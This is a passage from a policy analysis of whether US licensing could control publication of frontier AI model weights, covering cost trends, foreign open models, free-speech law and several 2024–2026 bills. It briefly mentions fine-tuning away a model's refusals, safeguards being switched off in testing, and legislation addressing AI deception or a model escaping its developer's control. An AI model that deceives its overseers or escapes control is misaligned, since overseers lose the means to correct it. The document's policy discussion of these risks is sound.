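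Filtering also doesn't stop a model from looking things up. Web browsing was one of the main reasons fine-tuned gpt-oss improved at biology. A model trained on nothing about a pathogen may still help someone who gives it the right papers. For a license, filtering would be one piece of evidence that a model was safe to publish, but testers would still have to attack the model to see what it could do.

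### Releases between hosting and publishing

Seger and colleagues suggest several options between a closed service and a public download that could provide some of the benefits of open models with less risk. Some of these options would fit the license conditions quite well.

With a gated download, the developer gives the weights only to people it has vetted. This would satisfy a requirement to check customers, at least for the first recipients, and it lets researchers study the model in full. But the developer cannot monitor or withdraw the copies, and the LLaMA leak showed how quickly they can spread.

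A research API keeps the weights on the developer's servers but gives trusted outsiders more freedom to use and fine-tune the model than ordinary customers have. Because the developer can inspect the data these outsiders use and end their access, the developer could meet every condition in the table. But the outsiders depend on the developer's permission and never get a copy of the weights. Kapoor and colleagues note that companies regularly retire hosted models, so other scientists can't repeat experiments on them.

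Staged release is the only one of these options that can end in full publication. The developer first offers a small version of the model through an API, watches how people use it, fixes problems and then offers a larger one. Having to keep adding safeguards is a strong sign that the developer should not publish the weights, because users could remove those safeguards. If little goes wrong, it can publish with more confidence, although it still can't undo the decision.

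This would have suited the second tier in "Frontier AI Regulation", where a model might spend a year under observation before its developer could publish it. The wait would have put the developer at a disadvantage, since the best open models of 2026 are only about four months behind the leaders and a year-old model may attract few users. Seger and colleagues also point out that competitors can take a cautious developer's customers in the meantime, unless regulation makes the whole industry follow the same process. Licensing could have done that for American developers above the threshold, who would all have had to wait.

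## Could a US license have kept weights out of circulation?

A US license could have stopped American companies from publishing their most capable models, but developers in other countries would probably have published equally capable ones within a year. The best open-weight models now come from China, where an American agency can't require a license. Courts also haven't settled whether the First Amendment allows the government to require a license to publish weights.

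Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raised the enforcement problem in June 2023, a month after Altman's hearing. They pointed out in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published on AI as Normal Technology, that a malicious developer can ignore a licensing law, so the government would have to find people who were training models without permission. It could require data centers to report large training runs, as Smith had suggested. But as training gets cheaper, more people can afford it, so the surveillance would have to become "increasingly draconian" and other countries would have to cooperate. They thought licensing would "at most, buy a few years of time".

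They also expected licensing to create new risks by concentrating the industry. If thousands of apps use one company's model, a single security flaw affects them all, and every employer that screens résumés with that model may reject the same applicant. A license could be unenforceable and still threaten competition, because American companies would mostly obey the law while foreign and anonymous developers would not.

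### The cost of reaching a given capability

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example was Falcon, one of the best open language models of mid-2023. Its developers trained it on 384 Nvidia A100 chips for 60 days, which Narayanan and Kapoor estimated cost less than $1 million. At the rental prices they quoted, $1.44 to $4.10 per chip per hour, the training would have cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million, though large customers usually pay less.

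A license for frontier models would not have covered Falcon, however. Even at full speed, those chips could have performed only 6.2 × 10²³ operations, about 1/160 of the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold that Anderljung and colleagues gave as an example. Falcon's low cost is therefore weak evidence of whether officials could have tracked the few companies training much larger models. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that a license limited to the most powerful models was perhaps "more feasible", but expected those models to become cheap as well.

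They noted that training an image classifier to a fixed standard became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7 times cheaper each year. At that rate, the cost of a $100 million model would fall to $1 million in eight and a half years. If costs fell by a factor of three each year, the slowest of the estimates for language models cited earlier, the same drop would take a little over four years. The forecast of "a few years" was therefore reasonable in 2023.

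Figures from Epoch AI show what happened next. Higher scores on its index mean greater general capability.

| Model | Released | Weights | Training FLOP (estimated) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Private | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | May 2025 | Open | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 142 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Private | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Open | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

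Just over two years after GPT-4, DeepSeek had published a much better model trained with about a fifth of the computation. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched xAI's Grok 4 within seven months, apparently with about 1/86 of the computation. That comparison is rough, because Epoch AI calls its Grok 4 estimate speculative and other companies reached similar scores with far less computation than xAI used.

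Some of the savings may also depend on more expensive models. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one, and the usual estimates leave out the computation used to train the more capable model. A developer may be able to match a leading model cheaply only after another company has paid to build it. This weakens the claim that anyone will soon be able to train at the frontier, but it doesn't help a regulator much, because the cheaper model is just as capable however it was made.

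### How far behind are open models?

Estimates of how far open models lag behind hosted ones range from about three months to ten, depending on the date and the test. Epoch AI put the average lag at three months in October 2025 and has since put it at four. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

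Open models lag further behind closed ones on private tests, which their developers can't see. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of eight to ten months on private tests but only four to six months on public ones. Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or not, so private results may better predict how a model would perform on an attacker's own problem.

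Open models are now closer to the frontier in hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that open models released between January and September 2025 were six to ten months behind, while the best ones it tested in 2026 were four to seven months behind. In one test, a model had to work through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, got about as far as a hosted Anthropic model released less than seven months earlier.

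These estimates suggest that Narayanan and Kapoor overestimated how long licensing could have kept a capability out of public circulation. If foreign open models were four to ten months behind the best hosted models, an agency that refused to let an American company publish a model as good as those would have kept that level of capability out of circulation for four to ten months rather than a few years.

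### Models published outside the United States

In January 2025, DeepSeek published R1, a model anyone could download. It reasons through a problem at length before answering, an approach OpenAI had introduced the previous September with o1, a hosted model. According to Epoch AI, R1 rivaled o1 at a thirtieth of the cost.

An American licensing law would have had no effect on DeepSeek's release of R1's weights. DeepSeek is based in Hangzhou and trained the model in China, so a US agency would have had no authority to demand its test results or refuse permission. At a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, R1 would not have needed a license even if an American company had built it.

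Other Chinese companies have since moved closer to the leaders. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and planned to release its weights on July 27. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), it beat models from Anthropic and OpenAI in tests of front-end coding (work on the parts of a website that users see). In a broader comparison of text models, it ranked above Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until that June, and cost 40% less.

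The headline is exaggerated, at least for hacking. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a simulated network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. In a test based on 41 real flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser, the leading models gained the ability to run arbitrary code in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 never did. But the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, which ordinary customers can't do, while Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. A criminal might therefore get more help from Kimi K3, even though it is less capable.

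By November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) had found in a joint report that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track. It also found that the United States had no open-weight alternative that could compete on price and performance. A licensing law that applied only to American developers would probably have made that problem worse.

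### What a license could do about foreign weights

The law could still apply to Americans who store foreign models or run them for customers. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that the government should ban models that fail a safety review, whether or not their weights are public. Most people get open models from a site like Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which must obey American law. MacCarthy compares the objection that criminals would get the weights anyway to the argument against gun control, and says a ban would at least drive dangerous models underground.

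The size of the best models supports his argument. Z.ai built its GLM-5.4 on a model with 750 billion parameters. At two bytes each, these take up 1,500 gigabytes, so holding them in memory requires 19 of the 80-gigabyte chips common in data centers. Compression can reduce that, but most people who wanted to run such a model would still need to rent hardware, and an American cloud company could refuse to rent it to them.

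If the US banned hosting a model, users could still rent computing power to run it in another country, and one downloaded copy can supply everyone else, as the torrents of LLaMA showed. Smaller models also catch up quickly. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models able to run on consumer graphics chips matched the best AI from a year earlier or less. A hosting ban would keep a dangerous model away from ordinary businesses, the users least likely to misuse it, but would only slow down a determined attacker. The ban may still be worth having for a model that can help make a pathogen, since an amateur who has to search for the file and find a foreign server may give up.

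The government could also require developers to pass a safety review before they can serve American customers. MacCarthy thinks this would give Washington leverage in talks with Beijing about controlling dangerous models. It is hard to put commercial pressure on a company that gives its product away, but Chinese developers also sell hosted access, and the House Homeland Security Committee believes they have begun to make money from their popularity. The pressure on them would increase as they earn more from American customers.

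The US government has so far been reluctant to use this leverage. An interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may supply to listed firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of October, the administration had not listed any Chinese open-weight developer over distillation. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) points out that even a listing would not stop Americans from downloading a listed company's published models.

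### How much is a delay worth?

A delay is useful if defenders use it to prepare. AISI describes the gap between hosted and open models as a window in which defenders can use the best hosted models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards. Six months is enough time to fix a lot of software, but usually not enough to develop a vaccine.

The gap is also partly a result of policy. Only a few companies can afford to train the largest models, and they need chips that the United States can restrict. On November 19, 2026, the Commerce Department began requiring licenses to limit Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centers outside China. Moonshot expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that computing power entirely, according to people familiar with the matter quoted in The Business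 Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, which has roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November, but the new limits could delay it into 2027.

This is good evidence that licensing can slow a foreign developer, but the license here covers access to chips, not models. It resembles Smith's plan to license data centers more than the license Altman described. The effect may also shrink as Chinese companies adapt. Z.ai said a new design let GLM-5.4 match models three to four times its size. Stout cites a study of the 2007 American export controls on China, which found that the controls reduced imports of the targeted technologies at first but also led the affected firms to spend more on research and file more patents in those technologies.

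The Business Times' sources also blamed the delay to GLM-5.5 on better defenses against distillation. Stout writes that Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Each account averaged only about 670 exchanges, so one alone might not have looked unusual. The White House's science adviser has said that Moonshot built Kimi K3 by distilling an Anthropic model on an industrial scale.

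If distillation matters this much, American policy could delay foreign open models by protecting hosted ones. A ban on publishing weights would not help, since the copying happens through the API. The customer checks in Microsoft's 2023 plan might have helped, because verifying customers' identities would have made it harder to open thousands of false accounts. Those checks were among the conditions that an open-weight developer could not meet, so the part of the license most useful against foreign competitors would not have helped control weights that were already public.

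### Prior restraint and the encryption cases

A license requirement for publishing weights could also fail in an American court, because people would need official permission before putting something online. Under the First Amendment, courts are especially reluctant to allow prior restraints, which block speech in advance instead of punishing the speaker afterward. Prior restraints include court orders against printing a newspaper article and rules that make people submit their work to an official before publishing it.

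Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, distinguish two kinds of prior restraint. A classic prior restraint forbids the publication of particular information, and the government has to show that publishing it would pose a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. An administrative prior restraint is a licensing process, which courts are more willing to allow if it limits officials' power. In 1965, for example, the Supreme Court ruled that a film licensing system had to provide a quick decision and prompt review by a court, and that the censor had to prove that the film was not protected by the First Amendment.

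The closest precedent for weights comes from encryption. In the 1990s the government treated strong encryption software like a weapon and required a license to export it, which included posting it on the internet. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, along with a paper explaining it. He sued, arguing that the rules kept him from teaching his own work or discussing it at conferences.

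In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, a panel of the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court ruled two to one for Bernstein in 1999. The majority reasoned that programmers use source code, the text they write programs in, to explain ideas to one another. It therefore considered the license a prior restraint, and found it unconstitutional because it gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for a decision and did not provide for court review of a refusal.

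*Bernstein* is not binding on any court, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew the ruling so that more of its judges could rehear the case. The government loosened the export rules first, and the rehearing never took place. The majority also limited its reasoning to source code, leaving out object code, which computers run and people can't easily read.

Two other appeals courts reached similar conclusions about source code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another encryption case, the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that judges should consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. The Second Circuit agreed in 2001 that code can be both expressive and functional, and upheld an order barring a website from publishing a program that broke DVD copy protection. A law can thus restrict code because of what it does, even if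 the code is partly speech.

Judging by *Bernstein*, a license's chances in court might have depended on its details. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework set no standard for refusing a license and no deadline for a decision, and the same gaps had helped defeat the encryption rules. Altman's proposal to measure a model against set scores would have left officials less discretion. A bill based on either could have added deadlines and a right to appeal to a court.

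### Are model weights speech?

All of this matters only if publishing weights counts as speech. Alan Rozenshtein, who co-wrote *Untangling AI Openness*, argued in Lawfare that it does not. People use source code to express ideas to each other, he wrote, whereas weights work only as instructions for a machine. He was answering the claim, made in a public comment, that restrictions on weights would "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue".

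Mark and Scher agree with Rozenshtein. They think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write, read and debate, but not the resulting weights, because people don't discuss the trillions of numbers individually and even experts mostly can't tell what they mean. They compare weights to object code. If a court ruled that weights are protected, they expect that a licensing system could still survive as an administrative prior restraint. They see slow government rulemaking as the bigger obstacle.

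The best case on the other side starts with a model's outputs. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that the First Amendment protects them because Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source. He adds that a company makes expressive choices when it selects training data and sets guardrails, much as an editor does. A lawyer could extend this argument to weights, since they contain the results of those choices and nobody can run the model without them. A ban on publishing weights would then restrict speech, a little as a ban on selling printing presses would.

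Barthold's argument was about outputs, however, and is difficult to extend to weights. Under a license for weights, people could still use the same model through an API and read whatever it wrote. Scientists learn a great deal from studying weights, but they also learn from studying viruses, and a vial of virus isn't speech. The argument against protection seems stronger for weights alone, though a court might think differently if officials refused a license because they disliked the views expressed in a model's outputs.

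No American court appears to have ruled on whether weights are speech. The nearest recent decision involves Defense Distributed, a company that wants to share designs for 3D-printed firearms. In February 2026 the Third Circuit said that computer code can be protected speech but that the company had not offered enough facts to show that its code was expressive, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026). Under that approach, someone who wanted to publish weights would have to show what the file communicates to people, which is much harder than showing what it does.

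### Export controls and published weights

The US government already requires licenses to export some technology, but its rules generally exempt anything published, which would normally include open weights.

On January 13, 2025, in its last week in office, the Biden administration issued a rule on the spread of advanced AI, usually called the diffusion rule. It mostly covered chips but also created the first export category for model weights. As *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes, the category included certain closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and excluded any model whose weights were public.

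The result looks backward, because a company could have needed a license to copy its private weights to a single secure data center overseas, but not to publish the same file worldwide. One explanation is that export rules have long excluded published information. The exemption also had little effect at the time, since the largest well-known open model, Llama 3.1 405B, was trained with only 38% of the threshold amount of computing. It would have mattered more once a developer wanted to publish a model above the threshold, but the Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

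In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that the company needed a license to export two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign national, even one inside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not check every user's nationality in real time.

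The order's legality is doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that an export normally involves releasing the technology itself, and someone who types a question into a hosted model never receives the weights. Giving the weights to a foreigner, however, probably would be a release. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) recounts that the software company Legion LegalTech sued over the order but dropped the case after Anthropic's customers abroad got their access back. The court therefore never decided whether the order was legal.

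Export law therefore most clearly covers weights that a company sends abroad privately. Whether it covers hosted models is uncertain, but the government can get quick results there because the company can shut down the service. Published weights are mostly exempt, and an order to withdraw them would come too late. Commerce might send its letter before a developer publishes, but a judge would probably have to decide whether the government was restraining speech.

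A ban on importing foreign weights would face a problem under a different law. The president has broad emergency powers to block foreign transactions, but Congress excluded "informational materials" from those powers. Stout notes that courts relied on the exclusion when they stopped parts of the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. Congress could avoid the exclusion by passing a new statute against downloading or hosting particular models. But if weights count as speech, the statute would have to overcome Americans' right to receive speech, which the Supreme Court has applied even to foreign propaganda.

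## Later bills that would require approval before release

In April 2024, seven months after Blumenthal and Hawley announced their framework, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed a license that could expressly allow a developer to publish a frontier model's weights. In December they and Maggie Hassan introduced a bill based on that plan. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their own bill in September 2025. All three texts start from a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but they would give officials very different powers over a finished model.

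| | Romney–Reed–Moran–King framework (April 2024) | Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (December 2024) | AI Risk Evaluation Act (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Over 10²⁶ operations, and either general-purpose or meant for a dangerous field | Much the same, but only for models accessible to US users | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Who decides | Left open | Commerce Department | Energy Department |
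| Can officials stop a release? | Yes, by refusing a license | Yes, by prohibiting it after a review | Only if the developer doesn't cooperate |
| Open weights | Low-risk models could get a license for open release | Publishing counts as deployment | Publishing counts as deployment |
| Outcome | Led to the December bill | Expired in January 2025 | No action after referral to committee, as of June 2026 |

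### A license for open release

The April framework covered only biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear risks. A developer would notify an oversight body before it started training, build in safeguards against those four risks and protect the model from theft. It would then need a license before release, and the kind of license would determine how widely it could share the model. *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), as recorded in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, states that low-risk models "could be licensed for open-source deployment". Riskier models might get a license only for vetted customers or limited public use.

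None of the 2023 proposals had been this explicit. Under the senators' plan, a developer licensed to serve vetted customers would have broken its license terms by posting the weights online, however well the model had done on its tests. A developer with the right license, though, could have published a frontier model knowing that this was legal. The plan was stricter on the least risky models than "Frontier AI Regulation", because it required a license for even a harmless model above the threshold, while the paper's lowest tier added no restrictions.

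The framework doesn't define "low risk". Officials would have considered only whether a model had sufficient safeguards, but a model that relies on filters may be low-risk as a hosted service and high-risk as a download. To decide whether a developer could publish the weights, officials would have had to assess the model's risk as if the weights were already public, and the framework doesn't include this step.

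It does handle security sensibly. Developers would have to make sure that models "are not leaked prematurely or stolen", and "prematurely" suggests that the duty ends once a developer has permission to publish. Altman's proposal left unclear how a developer could both guard its weights and release them.

The senators offered four options for the agency without choosing one: a committee of several agencies, the Commerce Department, the Energy Department or a new body. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Sen. Jack Reed's office, described the plan as limited to models "still yet to be developed" and asked for comments by May 17.

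The Center for AI Policy, which had wanted the Blumenthal–Hawley framework to be tougher, published a model bill the same month. Its Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act would have created an agency to issue permits for training and releasing the riskiest systems. The center still welcomed the senators' narrower bill that December. Its director, Jason Green-Lowe, said in *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* that it was the first federal bill "to provide for robust oversight of frontier AI systems".

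### The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act

The December bill would have let the government prohibit a model's deployment instead of requiring developers to get a license. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) would have set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, with $50 million and an under secretary confirmed by the Senate. A developer that wanted to deploy a covered model would run a test designed by the office and submit the results with a written notice. The under secretary could then review the model and prohibit its deployment if it posed "insufficiently mitigated" chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks to national security. Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model could go to prison for up to 10 years.

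The under secretary would not have had to review every model, and a developer that heard nothing could have gone ahead. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Sen. Hassan's office, called this a "presumption of approval". The bill would still have done most of what a license does, because officials could have refused a model before its release, but they would have had to act to stop it.

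The office might not have been able to stop a release in time. The bill gave it 90 days to finish a review but did not require the developer to wait for the result. It prohibited only the deployment of models that the office had already rejected. Read literally, the bill allowed a developer to send its notice on Monday and publish the weights on Tuesday. The Commerce Department could have required a waiting period by regulation, because the bill let it set timelines, but the requirement was so important for open weights that it belonged in the statute.

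The bill drops the tiers and has no separate approval for open release. The under secretary can only allow deployment or prohibit it. An official who thought a model was safe to host but not to publish would have had no obvious way to say so. The office could perhaps have rejected the open release and let the developer ask for another review with a plan for hosted access. The bill also doesn't make clear whether a company whose model was approved as a hosted service would have to notify the office again before publishing the weights. If it did not, the developer could have used its filters to pass the review and then released the model without them.

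The definition of "deploy" is also unclear. It means to release, sell or otherwise provide access to a model "outside the custody of the developer", including by releasing an open-source model, so publishing weights clearly counts. But a hosted model never leaves its developer's custody, so a company that offered only an API could have argued that it wasn't deploying anything. The sponsors almost certainly didn't intend this, since it would have exempted most of the leading models.

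The bill's test uses a form of marginal risk. The office would set a "baseline risk", meaning how able a person is to create one of these threats without access to any covered frontier model. Anderljung and colleagues had left open whether a developer can point to what criminals already get from a rival's model. Under the bill it could not if the rival's model was also above 10²⁶ operations. The rule would also have slowed the gradual rise in accepted risk that Wallace and colleagues later warned about, because approving one covered model would not have raised the baseline for the next.

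Smaller models would still have raised the baseline. Kimi K2.5, for example, was trained with about a seventeenth of the threshold amount of computation. Whatever an attacker can learn from such a model would have been part of the baseline, so developers of larger models could have cited it as a reason to let them publish.

In other ways the bill was easier on open developers than the plans of 2023. The safety practices it required could only cover methods used "during the development and training" of a model, such as removing dangerous material from the data. The office could not have used them to make developers monitor their users, and the bill did not require developers to withdraw a model at short notice. Only companies that sell advanced chips or rent out computing power to foreigners would have had to check their customers. An open-weight developer could have met nearly all of these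 conditions. The test itself would have been difficult if the office had insisted on testing fine-tuned versions, which the bill left it to decide.

The bill also counts people who fine-tune a covered model as developers. Anyone who downloaded and adapted such a model would have had to run the government's test and send a notice before posting the new version. This would have closed a gap in the earlier proposals, but it would have been a lot to ask of hobbyists. If Llama had been above the threshold, the office could have received many thousands of notices, to be handled by a staff paid from its $50 million.

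The bill also covers foreign models if people in the United States can use them, which would include any model that anyone can download. But a Chinese developer could ignore it. One remedy, which MacCarthy later proposed, would be to stop American websites and cloud companies from offering a prohibited model. The bill doesn't do this, because only a developer can "deploy" a model under its definition. A site like Hugging Face that only stored the file would not be breaking the law.

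Owners of very large data centers would have had to report their locations. The cutoff was 10²⁰ operations per second, equal to about 320,000 of the A100 chips that Meta used for LLaMA. A data center of that size could reach the 10²⁶-operation threshold in under 12 days at full speed, or in 29 days at 40% of full speed, which is typical. At that typical rate, a developer could have trained a covered model in a center a quarter of that size in about four months without anyone having to report the building. The developer would still have had to report on its safety practices, but if it didn't, the government would have had few other ways to find it.

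A developer whose model the office rejected would get an explanation and could appeal to the secretary of commerce, who would have another 90 days to decide. The first review, the five days for the office to announce its result, and the appeal add up to 185 days. By then a foreign competitor might have published an equally good model. The deadlines and the written explanation would have helped the bill in court, since the encryption rules in *Bernstein* had no firm deadline. But the bill provides no appeal to a judge, another safeguard the court had looked for.

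The senators introduced the bill on December 19, 2024, about two weeks before that Congress ended and Romney retired. It went to the Commerce Committee and expired there. AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) lists it as defunct.

### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill of 2025

Two years after proposing a licensing regime, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill that puts off the decision about licensing. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would create a testing program in the Energy Department within 90 days. The department would use the results to recommend permanent rules to Congress, including "licensing requirements", within 360 days and would update its recommendations every year. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

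Developers would have to take part in the program and, on request, give the department whatever it needed for it, which could include the model's code, training data and weights. Nobody could deploy a covered model without meeting both duties. The fine for a violation would be at least $1 million a day, which was the maximum under the Romney bill.

The bill would not let the government block a release based on test results. The department would give the developer a report on the risks and recommend ways to contain them, but the model would not have to pass the tests and the developer would not have to follow the advice. A company could learn that its model helps people build weapons and still publish the weights the next day. The bill would require testing but not a license, so on paper it is weaker than what Altman had asked for in 2023.

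In practice the department might have more power than that. The bill does not specify what a developer must do to "participate", how long testing may take or when a developer has handed over enough material. If officials decided that participation meant waiting for the tests to finish, they could delay a release for months by asking for more. A developer that disagreed would risk at least $30 million in fines for a month's violation, and the bill provides no procedure for appeal. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a commentary on the bill, concluded that it gives the department no regulatory oversight but amounts to "a de facto regulatory scheme" certain to grow into an active one. The *Review* also noted that the bill provides no new funding, which would make delays more likely.

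The bill's definition of "deploy" is almost the same as the Romney bill's and expressly covers "releasing an open-source advanced artificial intelligence system". A developer would therefore have to join the program before publishing a model's weights. After the developer joined, the bill would not stop it from publishing or require it to monitor users, check their identities or recall copies.

Giving the weights to the government would be less risky for a developer about to publish them than for one that keeps them secret, which would have to worry about how well the Energy Department protects them. Handing over training data would still be a concern for the many open developers that keep their data private.

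The department could learn things from the weights that it could not learn through an API. The bill calls for testers as skilled as "sophisticated malicious actors" and for methods at least as good as real jailbreaks. It doesn't mention fine-tuning, but testers with the weights could use it to remove a model's refusals, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The testing would be classified, so outside researchers might never see the results, even for a published model.

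The list of risks is much longer than in the Romney bill and includes loss of control, deception by the AI system, threats to critical infrastructure, and "significant erosion" of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets. Some of these are hard to test for in a single model. For example, nobody can test before release whether a model will damage the labor market. The department would also study options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including "potential nationalization". This assignment is unusually broad for a program that only collects information, and it suggests that the senators expected much stronger measures later.

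Like the Romney bill, this one covers people who change a model as well as the company that first trained it. A "developer" is anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or "substantially modifies" a covered system for use in commerce. A small company that substantially modified a downloaded model would have to join the program before sharing its version, and would be subject to the same minimum fine as OpenAI. The word "owns" could even cover a business that merely keeps a copy, although a court might reject that reading as absurd.

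At first, though, the bill would have affected few open developers. It would have exempted Kimi K2.5 but covered Grok 4, which is about as capable. If officials expected a dangerous open model below the threshold, the Energy Department could have proposed a new definition to cover it, but the definition would have taken effect only if Congress passed a resolution approving it.

The Senate sent the bill to its Commerce Committee on September 29, 2025, the day the two men introduced it. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) still listed the referral as the latest action in June 2026. The idea also appears in other drafts. A long AI bill from Sen. Blackburn's office has a title on risk with the same headings as the 2025 bill, including "Obligation to participate" and "Advanced artificial intelligence evaluation program".

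### The negotiations of 2026

By the summer of 2026 lawmakers were drafting several competing bills, and most relied on reporting, audits and a power to intervene in serious cases. In July Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would provide federal oversight of both development and deployment. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, it would create a public registry of large frontier developers and make them disclose who owns them. They would also have to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, and three of the four kinds of incident would count even if nobody had been harmed. *Congress moves at tech pace* concludes that the government would see a lot but could "still only act on large events".

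Meanwhile, senators from both parties were negotiating a bill that might have come closer to a license. Gold (2026) reported on September 10, in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, that they might introduce it as early as the following week. The negotiators wanted to give companies a duty of care and the government the power to block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

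A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The secretary of commerce might have been able to ask developers for proof that they were taking those steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Rozen's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (2026) reports that federal courts would also have had a role.

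This differs from a license because a developer could go ahead without waiting for government approval. Officials would have to notice a problem, ask for evidence and then act, so the power to block would be of little use for open weights unless developers had to give notice before release. A duty of care might still influence the decision to publish. If a court could later ask whether releasing weights that anyone could fine-tune was reasonable, a careful company would want good test results on record before release.

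A day after reporting the bill's momentum, Gold (2026) wrote in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that the negotiators were divided over how far it should go. By September 16 the window to pass anything before the November elections was "essentially shut", according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*. Two weeks later the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bill before the elections, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

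Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried to pass a separate bill that would have given a new AI Safety Board 45 days of access to models, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, reported on October 1 that Warner would keep trying. Forty-five days is half the review period in the Romney bill and not much time to test a model thoroughly, especially if testers have to fine-tune it first. To have the power of a licensing agency, the board would have needed not only access to a model but also the authority to keep it off the market at the end of the 45 days.

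### Powers to block a model in an emergency

In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators, whom the developers could pay, would periodically examine companies and their models and report any such danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing an assessment.

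Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. Anthropic told Politico that the draft contained "sensible policies" that it had been advocating since June.

The word "imminent" is a poor fit for open weights. A published model may do no harm for months, until someone fine-tunes it or connects it to better tools. The government could still prevent that harm on the day of release, but it might be unable to show then that the harm was about to happen. A rule for open weights would have to be based on how likely serious harm was over the whole life of the model. Periodic evaluations have a similar weakness, because a developer could publish a model between two of them.

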